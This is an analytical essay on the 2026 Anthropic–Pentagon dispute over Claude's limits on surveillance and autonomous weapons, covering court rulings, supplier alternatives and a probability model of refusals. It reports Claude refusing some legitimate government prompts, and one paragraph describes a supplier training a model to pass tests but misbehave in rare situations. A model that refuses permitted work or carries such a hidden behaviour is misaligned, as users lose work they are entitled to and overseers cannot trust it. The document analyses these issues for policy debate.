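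Claude's refusals have often interfered with legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. A public health agency has to ask about dangerous diseases, and its questions can presumably resemble a terrorist's. Intelligence analysts have to read about violence. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on the appeals court record, adds that Claude refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence.

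Anthropic built Claude Gov partly to solve this problem. Lin attributed the refusals at the health agency to the agency's use of the general commercial model "rather than a specially tailored Claude Gov model". This implies that Anthropic had trained the government version to refuse less. The government version can also analyze top secret documents. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the agency's access, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

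Violent language, secret documents and lists of suspects are some of the few warning signs that a model can detect in a prompt. Once Anthropic trains Claude Gov to treat them as normal, the model has less basis for refusing when an agency uses the same material for serious abuse. Anthropic could try to train the model to refuse a narrower set of requests, such as those to monitor Americans in bulk, but Claude would still have to work out whose data it was reading and why.

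Uses are hardest to tell apart when autonomous weapons are involved. Claude might receive an image and a request to mark the armored vehicles, and that request could come from a commander who reviews every strike or from a fully automatic weapon. Refusing would make Claude useless to the commander, but by complying it may be choosing targets for the weapon. Better training won't solve this unless Claude also gets reliable information about how its answers are used.

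### The enforcement dilemma

A supplier that cannot enforce a limit has to trust the customer to respect it, but if the supplier can enforce it, the customer can argue that the product might fail in the middle of a war. A general could reasonably worry about this, because a classifier in the cloud might mistake a lawful order for a forbidden one.

The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument in September 2026, when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain. The majority wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing government tasks. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure "whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply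 Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a passage saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

This account of the technology conflates two kinds of restriction. Claude's trained refusals can interrupt a task, but the contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous warfare cannot, because on the facts before Lin, a disagreement about the contract had no effect on a model already in use. Anthropic was still accused of being a company that might interfere with military operations, although it had given up almost all control over the deployed model.

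The accusation makes more sense for future models. A supplier could in theory "poison" the next version by training it to behave well in tests and badly in some rare situation. Testers might miss this, since they cannot try every prompt. But every supplier of a large model could do this. The government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could no longer trust the company. A supplier that gives up the ability to monitor and switch off a model can therefore still be accused of being unreliable, because it still trains the model.

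OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows that a customer does not always object to technical control by a supplier. The Pentagon signed it even though OpenAI kept far more power to interrupt military use than Anthropic ever had, including through classifiers that OpenAI can change after deployment. The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon did not expect OpenAI's limits to get in its way. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and the agreement's weapons clause mostly follows the department's own rules.

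If that is right, a government will tolerate enforcement mainly where the limit matches what it already intends to do. Such a limit is still useful because it can catch a rogue unit or make a later change of policy more awkward. A conflict would be harder to resolve if OpenAI's classifiers blocked something the Pentagon considered lawful and urgent. OpenAI has "full discretion" over its safety layer, but the contract also permits "all lawful purposes", and the published excerpts do not establish which would prevail.

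### Could auditors or logs for Congress get around it?

Both ideas try to separate the ability to see how a model is used from the ability to stop it. Suppose Claude Gov's monitor kept its risk scores and the prompts behind them, and a cleared auditor who worked for neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon reviewed a sample every month. The auditor could not interrupt an operation, so the Pentagon could not object that the audit might make the model fail in battle. The auditor could also ask about facts that a classifier cannot check, such as who sold the data or whether an officer reviewed the targets.

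An auditor would be a clear improvement on taking the customer's word, but would need clearance and access from the government under review. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic before giving it a top secret facility clearance, and a government that disliked an auditor's findings could presumably withhold access. The auditor also needs a rule to check against. If the contract allows any lawful use, the auditor can report only unlawful uses, so the legal purchase of location data would pass. The White House Accord already calls for outside auditors or evaluators to examine the companies' internal controls, but not what the government does with the models.

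Logs kept for Congress would avoid the government's best objection to company limits, which is that private executives should not supervise the military. Overseeing the military is part of Congress's job. Committee staff with clearances could search the logs for uses that Congress had forbidden, and the committees could respond by cutting funding or changing the law, which a company cannot do.

The Anthropic case gives reason to doubt that such reporting would work well. Before the Pentagon designates a supply chain risk under the law at issue in Lin's court, it must tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures it considered and why they would not be enough. Hegseth sent six identical notices without that discussion, and Congress did not ask for more. An agency would find it harder to omit information from automatic logs than from a letter, provided it could not edit the logs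 or move sensitive work to an unlogged system, but someone in Congress would still have to read them.

Requiring suppliers to report incidents would not reveal misuse they cannot see. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers. A supplier in OpenAI's position might be able to report misuse. Anthropic could report flaws it found in its own models, but not a forbidden use of Claude Gov that it had no means of seeing. To get such uses reported, Congress would have to place the duty on the agency that holds the logs or give someone outside the agency the right to read them.

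## What a government can do when a supplier refuses

A company that cannot enforce a limit can still refuse to sign a contract that omits it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February 2026, two days after the Pentagon threatened to invoke one law to force it to supply Claude anyway. Within a week of the refusal, the US government stopped using the company and blacklisted it under two other laws. Two federal courts have since ruled on the blacklisting, and they disagree about the government's reasons for it.

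### From contract talks to blacklist

The negotiations were polite for most of the winter. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. In January Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

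By then, the only remaining disagreement was over Anthropic's limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report in the conservative outlet RedState, notes that Anthropic had permitted the military to use Claude even for weapons development.

The dispute then became public. American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic put in the court record trace its concerns about Claude to that operation. Newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Amodei published his essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons and discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. In their emails, he and Michael both complained about the "noise."

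On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses." If the company refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to the military, immediately designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and barring it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

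Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, this would bar a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

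Agencies with no role in war, including the Treasury and the housing finance regulator, complied within days. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewalls against Anthropic's tools. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models.

Afterward, Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum, dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations the next day. The determinations cited section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

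Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because a company excluded under section 4713 must bring its challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Its other claims went to Judge Lin in California, who on 26 March issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation.

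The D.C. Circuit in Washington was less sympathetic at this stage, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The judges thought Anthropic faced only a "relatively contained" financial loss, and they did not want courts managing how the military gets its AI during a war.

### Buying from another company

The government's simplest response to a refusal is to buy from another supplier. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* quotes Judge Lin as saying in March that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon was free to find a vendor that would allow all lawful uses. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

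The legal conditions on dropping a supplier are mild. An agency must follow its contracts and the ordinary procurement rules, which normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before the government bars it from future work. The Constitution also limits an agency's reasons for dropping a contractor. At a hearing, the government's lawyer was reluctant to say whether it could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. Lin wrote that under existing precedent it could not.

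If a government stops contracting with a company, the company can keep its limit, but the limit no longer applies to that government. Anthropic could continue to forbid mass surveillance in its contracts, but the Pentagon would not have one. Whether the surveillance then happens with another company's model depends on the other suppliers.

The Pentagon argued that changing vendors would not have been enough, because Anthropic could still reach its systems as a subcontractor. This is a fair practical point, since Claude had come to the military through partners' platforms. But Michael's memorandum did not mention the problem. Lin also noted that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has barred. (Those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, an exception that might cover quite a lot of software.)

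### Making the company supply the model

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require companies to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them before other customers' orders. The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act let a company reject such an order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale," unless the department directs otherwise. A company can also reject an order for something it does not supply.

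Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were established terms of sale, since its agreements for military work had included them from the start. The Pentagon could have replied that the phrase covers things like price and delivery, and that Congress did not intend to let a seller's views on warfare block a wartime order. Both arguments are plausible, and neither court had to choose between them because Hegseth never issued the order.

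This option would weaken a company's limit more than the government's other options, because the government would keep the model without the restriction. An order would have been easy to carry out for the version of Claude already on military networks. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used that version nor switch it off, so removing two paragraphs from a contract would have been enough.

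Forcing Anthropic to train a new model that refused less would be much harder. Such an order would require months of skilled work from people who objected to it, and officials would struggle to tell whether they had done it properly. It is also more plausible that a company would sabotage its work if it were forced to do it than if it were free to leave, so the order might have created the risk of sabotage that the Pentagon later claimed to fear.

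The government used a weak form of compulsion. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Anthropic had already offered to help, so the threat was never tested.

The threat of compulsion later hurt the government in court. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security three days before calling it a threat to national security. She found this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. A less damning reading is that Hegseth badly wanted Claude and was listing every form of pressure he could think of. That reading would not help the government either, because Congress wrote section 3252 to protect military systems, not as a bargaining tool.

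### Section 3252 and the saboteur

In 2010, when Congress passed what became section 3252, it was worried that the global trade in information technology had left the military open to attack through its suppliers. Under this law, a supply chain risk exists when "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it, to spy on it or degrade it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of such adversaries.

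Before excluding a company, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available. He must also explain this to Congress. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. In Anthropic's case Michael wrote the assessment, although he was also negotiating the company's contract. He said that a reorganization had given his office responsibility for AI risks.

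The exclusion applies to national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, and it can cover subcontractors who supply parts of them. It does not stop a company from selling to other agencies, and it does not let the secretary forbid a defense contractor from buying the company's products for unrelated work.

Michael argued that a supplier that demands limits stricter than the law is trying to give itself "an operational veto," and that this alone makes it a supply chain risk. Lin rejected that argument on 27 August. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as hiding malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued about them for months. The government also cited the company's "hostile" statements in the press as a sign that it might turn to sabotage, but Lin found nothing connecting such public statements to secretly poisoning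 a model.

Lin was surely right about the text. If being stubborn about a contract made a supplier an adversary, almost anyone could count as one. The government argued in the alternative that courts should defer to the military's predictions about risk. Lin held that even the greatest deference requires some specific reason to expect sabotage, and in her view the government had offered none.

The ban on "any commercial activity" had even less legal support. The government conceded that no statute authorized it and did not defend it in court, but Hegseth never withdrew it. After the directives, more than a hundred worried business customers contacted Anthropic. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, though it had an interest in making the number large. By comparison, its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200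 million over two years.

Those sums show that the government's main leverage was the threat to Anthropic's business with customers who also sell to the military. A company can fairly easily give up one defense contract over a principle, but losing those customers is much harder to accept. A future supplier with less money than Anthropic, or with more defense contractors among its customers, might give in to the threat before a court could act on it.

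### Section 4713 and the manipulator

Hegseth's other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which both civilian agencies and the Pentagon can use. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, says the relevant provision, section 4713, is rarely used. The section's definition of a supply chain risk looks similar to the older one, but the risk can come from "any person" who might sabotage a product, add malicious functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation.

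Hegseth had to make similar findings about necessity and less intrusive measures. He also found an "urgent national security interest" in acting at once, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them on work for the department.

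The D.C. Circuit upheld this exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The decision depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate." Anthropic argued that because the word ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, it must also refer to something malicious. The majority replied that people can manipulate things for good reasons, and that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's motive.

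The court reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks. According to RedState, Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than a mere risk, and had "no reason to doubt" that the company acted with "noble intentions." The court then asked only whether Hegseth's fears were reasonable. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake.

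On the facts, the majority relied on Claude's refusals at a government agency and on the disagreement over the overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage." At the hearing in May, Katsas had similarly worried that the model was "still unpredictable," and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

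The majority's reading of "manipulate" is defensible English, but it is far too broad. The law applies to "any person," and every maker of a large commercial model trains it to refuse some requests. On this reading, OpenAI manipulates its models too, as does any company that trains its chatbot not to explain how to make nerve gas. The definition would then do little to separate dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones. That distinction would depend on the secretary's judgment that a particular refusal is a serious risk, and courts would review that judgment lightly.

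Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on roughly these grounds. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product was not that kind of threat. MeriTalk quotes her on the choice contractors now face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

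Under Section 4713, Anthropic can keep its terms and its refusals as long as it stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain. That condition makes a company's limits harder to keep, and the ruling may also change which limits companies choose. The majority was concerned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training." A supplier that put its limits only in the contract, and promised never to train them into the model, might therefore avoid exclusion. If companies draw that lesson, the ruling will encourage them to write limits they have no way to enforce.

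### Where the two rulings agree and conflict

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic for criticizing it publicly | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
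| When Anthropic should have had a hearing | Before the penalties took effect | Prompt notice and a chance to object afterward were enough |
| Result | Designation set aside; wider bans blocked | Exclusion stands |

The two courts conflict over the Constitution, but they can both be right about the statutes, because Congress worded each one differently. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged this, and it did not dispute Lin's conclusions that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none.

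Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Her best evidence was the government's own language. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling," and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The same limits had been in force for two years before that, and the Pentagon had given the company a top secret clearance. The majority in Washington agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, but it considered the dispute to be about a contract and saw no connection between the speech and the exclusion.

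The ultimatum of 24 February supports the D.C. Circuit. Two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth told Anthropic that he would designate it if it did not accept "all lawful uses," which sounds like a threat about a contract term. But the dispute had already been in the newspapers for weeks, and a contract dispute does not explain why the housing regulator had to stop using Claude. The refusal plausibly led the Pentagon to act, while anger at the company's public stance made the punishment so broad. The D.C. Circuit was judging only the narrowest part of the punishment that Lin was judging as a whole.

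The government also weakened its own explanation for excluding Anthropic. It wrote in Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin read this as conceding that signing the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have prevented the exclusion. A month later the D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic was excluded because it refused to sign. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the Pentagon had more than one reason, which it may well have had.

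The courts also disagreed about timing. Lin held that Anthropic should have been able to see and answer the accusations before the penalties took effect. Michael's main claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, was wrong, and the company could have corrected it with a letter. Lin relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own decision nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. That court had faulted the government for not letting Hesai respond first.

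In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit found it sufficient that the company could object after being excluded. According to the court's docket, Anthropic reported receiving the government's decision on reconsideration on 4 June, three months after the exclusion began. That is a long wait if the original decision rests on a factual mistake, though it would be easier to justify in a real emergency.

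For now, Anthropic is excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain but can still do business with other agencies, and defense contractors may use Claude in work unrelated to the military. The scope of the exclusion remains unclear. As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting database, a step Steptoe considers necessary for applying the ban broadly. Steptoe also says that the Pentagon has suggested banning Claude from some contractor systems even when they are not being used for Pentagon work, and that this may go beyond the statute.

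On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings by smaller panels in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are modest evidence, and the court had not yet ruled on the request when he wrote on 20 November.

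The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, in April. That appeal has also been on hold, since both sides asked the court to wait until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation, two appeals courts would have given different explanations of Hegseth's actions in a single week, and the Supreme Court might have to choose between them.

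### Who should decide how wars are fought

A serious claim about democracy underlies the legal arguments. Voters choose the president, the president appoints the secretary of war, and Congress can investigate or defund them both, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. When Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, he wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." After the September ruling, Michael welcomed an end to having private companies "insert their opinions in the chain of command."

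Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes the argument more carefully. He accepted Lin's point that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security." He also accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objected to a company that becomes "embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

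Much of the argument depends on the tool being "embedded." Soldiers learn a tool, other software comes to depend on it, and after a year or two the military can't easily do without it. The supplier's limits then constrain the military more than they did when the contract was signed. If a company could reinterpret those limits during a war, it would have a kind of power over national policy that no election had given it. That would be just as worrying whether the company's values were good or bad. People who are glad that Anthropic refused to support mass surveillance might feel differently about a supplier that refused to help defend an ally.

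Anthropic replied that it claimed no such power. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions," and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner." Anthropic said that the limits had been in the agreements from the start, and that if the Pentagon no longer wanted a supplier with those limits, Anthropic would help it leave.

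This is a good answer to the charge of seizing a veto, because a seller who states terms in advance and accepts that the buyer may go elsewhere is not commanding anyone. The answer is weaker if Michael's account of the December meeting is right and the Pentagon would have had to phone Anthropic for permission to make an exception. Having to get that approval in the middle of an operation would be close to what Thayer fears. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage limits.

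Some people who had once exercised this authority for the government also supported Anthropic. In the D.C. Circuit, it had briefs from former senior national security officials, from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and from Leon Panetta, a former secretary of defense, with the Institute for Security and Technology. The court listed fifteen supporting briefs for Anthropic and one, Thayer's, for the government. The former officials' support suggests that a person can believe in civilian control of the military and still object to what Hegseth did, because people who spent careers in the chain of command have little obvious reason to want software companies in it. But former officials can be wrong or partisan, and the number of briefs does not decide a case.

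The democratic argument most strongly supports the Pentagon's right to reject Anthropic's terms, which Anthropic never contested. It is a much weaker justification for punishing the company for offering them. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. That freedom would mean little if declining also meant losing private customers. The argument also applies to Hegseth, because Congress is elected too, and it had specified when he could exclude a supplier and what he had to explain to its committees first.

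## How much one supplier's refusal changes

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. How much its refusal restrained the Pentagon depends on where else the Pentagon could get the same capability and how long switching took.

### The companies that took Anthropic's place

Until late February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model approved for classified settings. xAI's Grok became the second the same week the talks collapsed, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI reached its agreement the day they collapsed. On 1 May the Pentagon announced a longer list of companies. Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* reports that their products would go onto networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's ratings for classified data.

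| Date in 2026 | Companies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Last week of February | xAI | Pentagon approves Grok for classified settings |
| 27 February | OpenAI | Agreement for classified work |
| 28 April | Google | The Information reports a deal for classified work |
| 1 May | Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Reflection | Pentagon announces agreements for its classified networks |
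| 31 August | OpenAI, xAI | ChatGPT and Grok join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil |

The last row covers unclassified work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that GenAI.mil is cleared only for sensitive unclassified data, though the Pentagon intends it for more than three million people.

Eight companies agreed to provide AI services on the Pentagon's classified networks, but not all of them could replace a model supplier that refused. Some had agreed to terms but had no formal contract, according to Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were relevant mostly because they run the secure clouds that host AI models. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* noted that Reflection, a start-up, had not yet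 released a model. Without these four, the Pentagon still had OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), and it needed only one replacement.

Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon, said the dispute had led it to seek "multiple different providers", according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). In September he said that relying on any single model had been a mistake. Using several suppliers seems sensible as procurement policy, but it also means that Anthropic's refusal probably made the next company's refusal less effective.

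### Models that nobody has to sell

The Pentagon's agreement with Nvidia covers its Nemotron models, which are open-weight, and Reflection is also working on open models. The Pentagon could retrain such a model to refuse fewer requests. A source told the Los Angeles Times that Nvidia's agreement requires uses consistent with civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law. If the two sides disagreed about what those terms require, the Pentagon would still have a working copy. Michael has described open models as a priority because he wants an American alternative to the Chinese ones.

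Meta had already found that a license does little to control an open model. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama into ChatBIT, a military chatbot for gathering intelligence and helping with operational decisions. Meta replied that its policy prohibited this use, which it did, but the policy had not prevented it. Three days after the report, Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies.

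ChatBIT may not have mattered much. The researchers had trained it on about 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount by AI standards, and a Meta executive doubted that this had achieved anything. Later evidence is more substantial. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed Chinese procurement records, patents and research papers and found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out combat-support missions by itself. These tenders and trade-show claims show that Chinese military buyers were looking for AI without needing a contract with any American company, though they are poor evidence of what works in the field.

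Some states also build their own systems. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel's military had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army disputed this and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In March 2025 +972 and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was training a large language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, partly because commercial models handled the spoken dialects badly. Few countries have as many military engineers as Israel, but the unit's most important resource for this model was the intercepted conversations, which no AI company could withhold.

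Many autonomous weapons need no language model. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, flies over an area, listens for an enemy radar and dives into it without anyone approving the particular target. Its maker sold it to several countries, including China. A frontier company's refusal is most likely to matter for mass surveillance, because large language models are good at reading millions of messages and writing a profile of each author. Even there, an agency could probably manage with a model a year out of date.

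### The odds with several suppliers

Suppose *n* companies could each supply a government, and each keeps a certain limit with probability *p*, independently of the others. The government can get around the limit if even one company drops it, so the limit holds with probability *p*^*n*. If each of five companies has an 80% chance of keeping the limit, it holds with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33.

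| Chance that each company keeps the limit | 1 supplier | 3 suppliers | 5 suppliers | 8 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |

For an 80% chance that all five suppliers refuse, each one would have to be about 96% likely to refuse. One company's refusal decides the outcome only if the other four also refuse. If each of those four has an 80% chance of refusing, there is a 41% chance (0.8^4) that they all do. If each has a 50% chance, the figure falls to about 6%.

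The events of early 2026 suggest a low *p*. Four companies held the Pentagon's large AI agreements, and Michigan Public reported on 27 February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to "lawful" use while Anthropic had not. Four companies is a tiny sample, and OpenAI would object to being grouped with Google and xAI, since it says its agreement contains limits similar to Anthropic's. Even so, one in four is hard to reconcile with a *p* of 80%.

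The companies also don't decide independently, because the same customer is pressing all of them. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) uses records from a freedom of information lawsuit to show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The pressure spread to smaller companies within days of the Pentagon blacklisting Anthropic. An investor cited in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* said that ten companies in his portfolio had backed away from Claude for defense work and were replacing it.

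MeriTalk reports that 17 former national security officials made a similar point to the D.C. Circuit in October, arguing that no company can keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration answered in November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Whoever is right about the law, chief executives who watched what happened to Anthropic have seen that refusing can hurt a company.

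Shared pressure lowers the odds because it lowers every company's *p* at once. If it cuts each company from 80% to 50%, the chance that all five hold falls from 33% to 3%. But the 80% may already be an average over calm years, when each company is at 95%, and equally common tense years, when each is at 65%. In that case, the limit survives in 77% of calm years and 12% of tense ones, or about 45% on average, compared with 33% if each company is always at 80%. For the same average *p*, all five are more likely to hold if they tend to hold or give in together than if they do so independently. But the higher average is not much use, because the tense years are when a government wants to cross the limit.

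A joint commitment would make the limit more likely to hold. If five companies jointly promised not to sell without the limit, and the promise had an 80% chance of holding, so would the limit. If only three of them joined, their promise and the other two companies' choices would amount to three independent decisions instead of five. With an 80% chance for each, the limit would have a 51% chance of holding. The events of 27 February show why joint commitment is difficult. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that morning that he shared Anthropic's red lines, and his company had its own agreement with the Pentagon by the end of the day.

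Competitors that jointly refuse to sell on certain terms may also face antitrust challenges, and the Pentagon could threaten to do to each of them what it did to Anthropic. The White House Accord shows that these companies can sign a common text, but they had the president's approval.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its *p* is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Once an open model is good enough for the task, refusals can only delay the forbidden use, however many companies refuse.

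### How long a refusal can hold things up

A supplier's refusal delays the Pentagon by at most the time a willing rival needs to catch up plus the time needed to install the rival's model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days from 5 March to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that installing a replacement would take about six months. If every closed supplier refused and the Pentagon had to use open models, the delay would therefore be ten months at most. If a rival at the frontier was willing to sell, as OpenAI was, the delay would be at most six months.

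Both figures are rough. The four-month lag describes general capability, and a model that is unusually strong in one field could stay ahead there for longer. The removal period was a deadline, not a measurement, and the Pentagon missed it. In March the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving military operations in Iran off Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* also reports this confirmation.

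Accounts of those months conflict. Michael said in September that all the work on Maven, Palantir's military data platform, had moved to other models "months ago". *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites several people who said that Claude was embedded in Maven and still in use until the week before the October announcement, including for operations against Iran. Michael had reason to make the switch sound easy. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, but they included former officials and contractors who knew the systems. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed these models are "not just plug and play".

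The military used Claude throughout the 220 days. The delay applied only to the two uses that Anthropic forbade, and only if the Pentagon respected a contract that Anthropic could not enforce. The Pentagon said it was not trying to do either of those things. If so, the refusal delayed nothing that anyone had planned for 2026.

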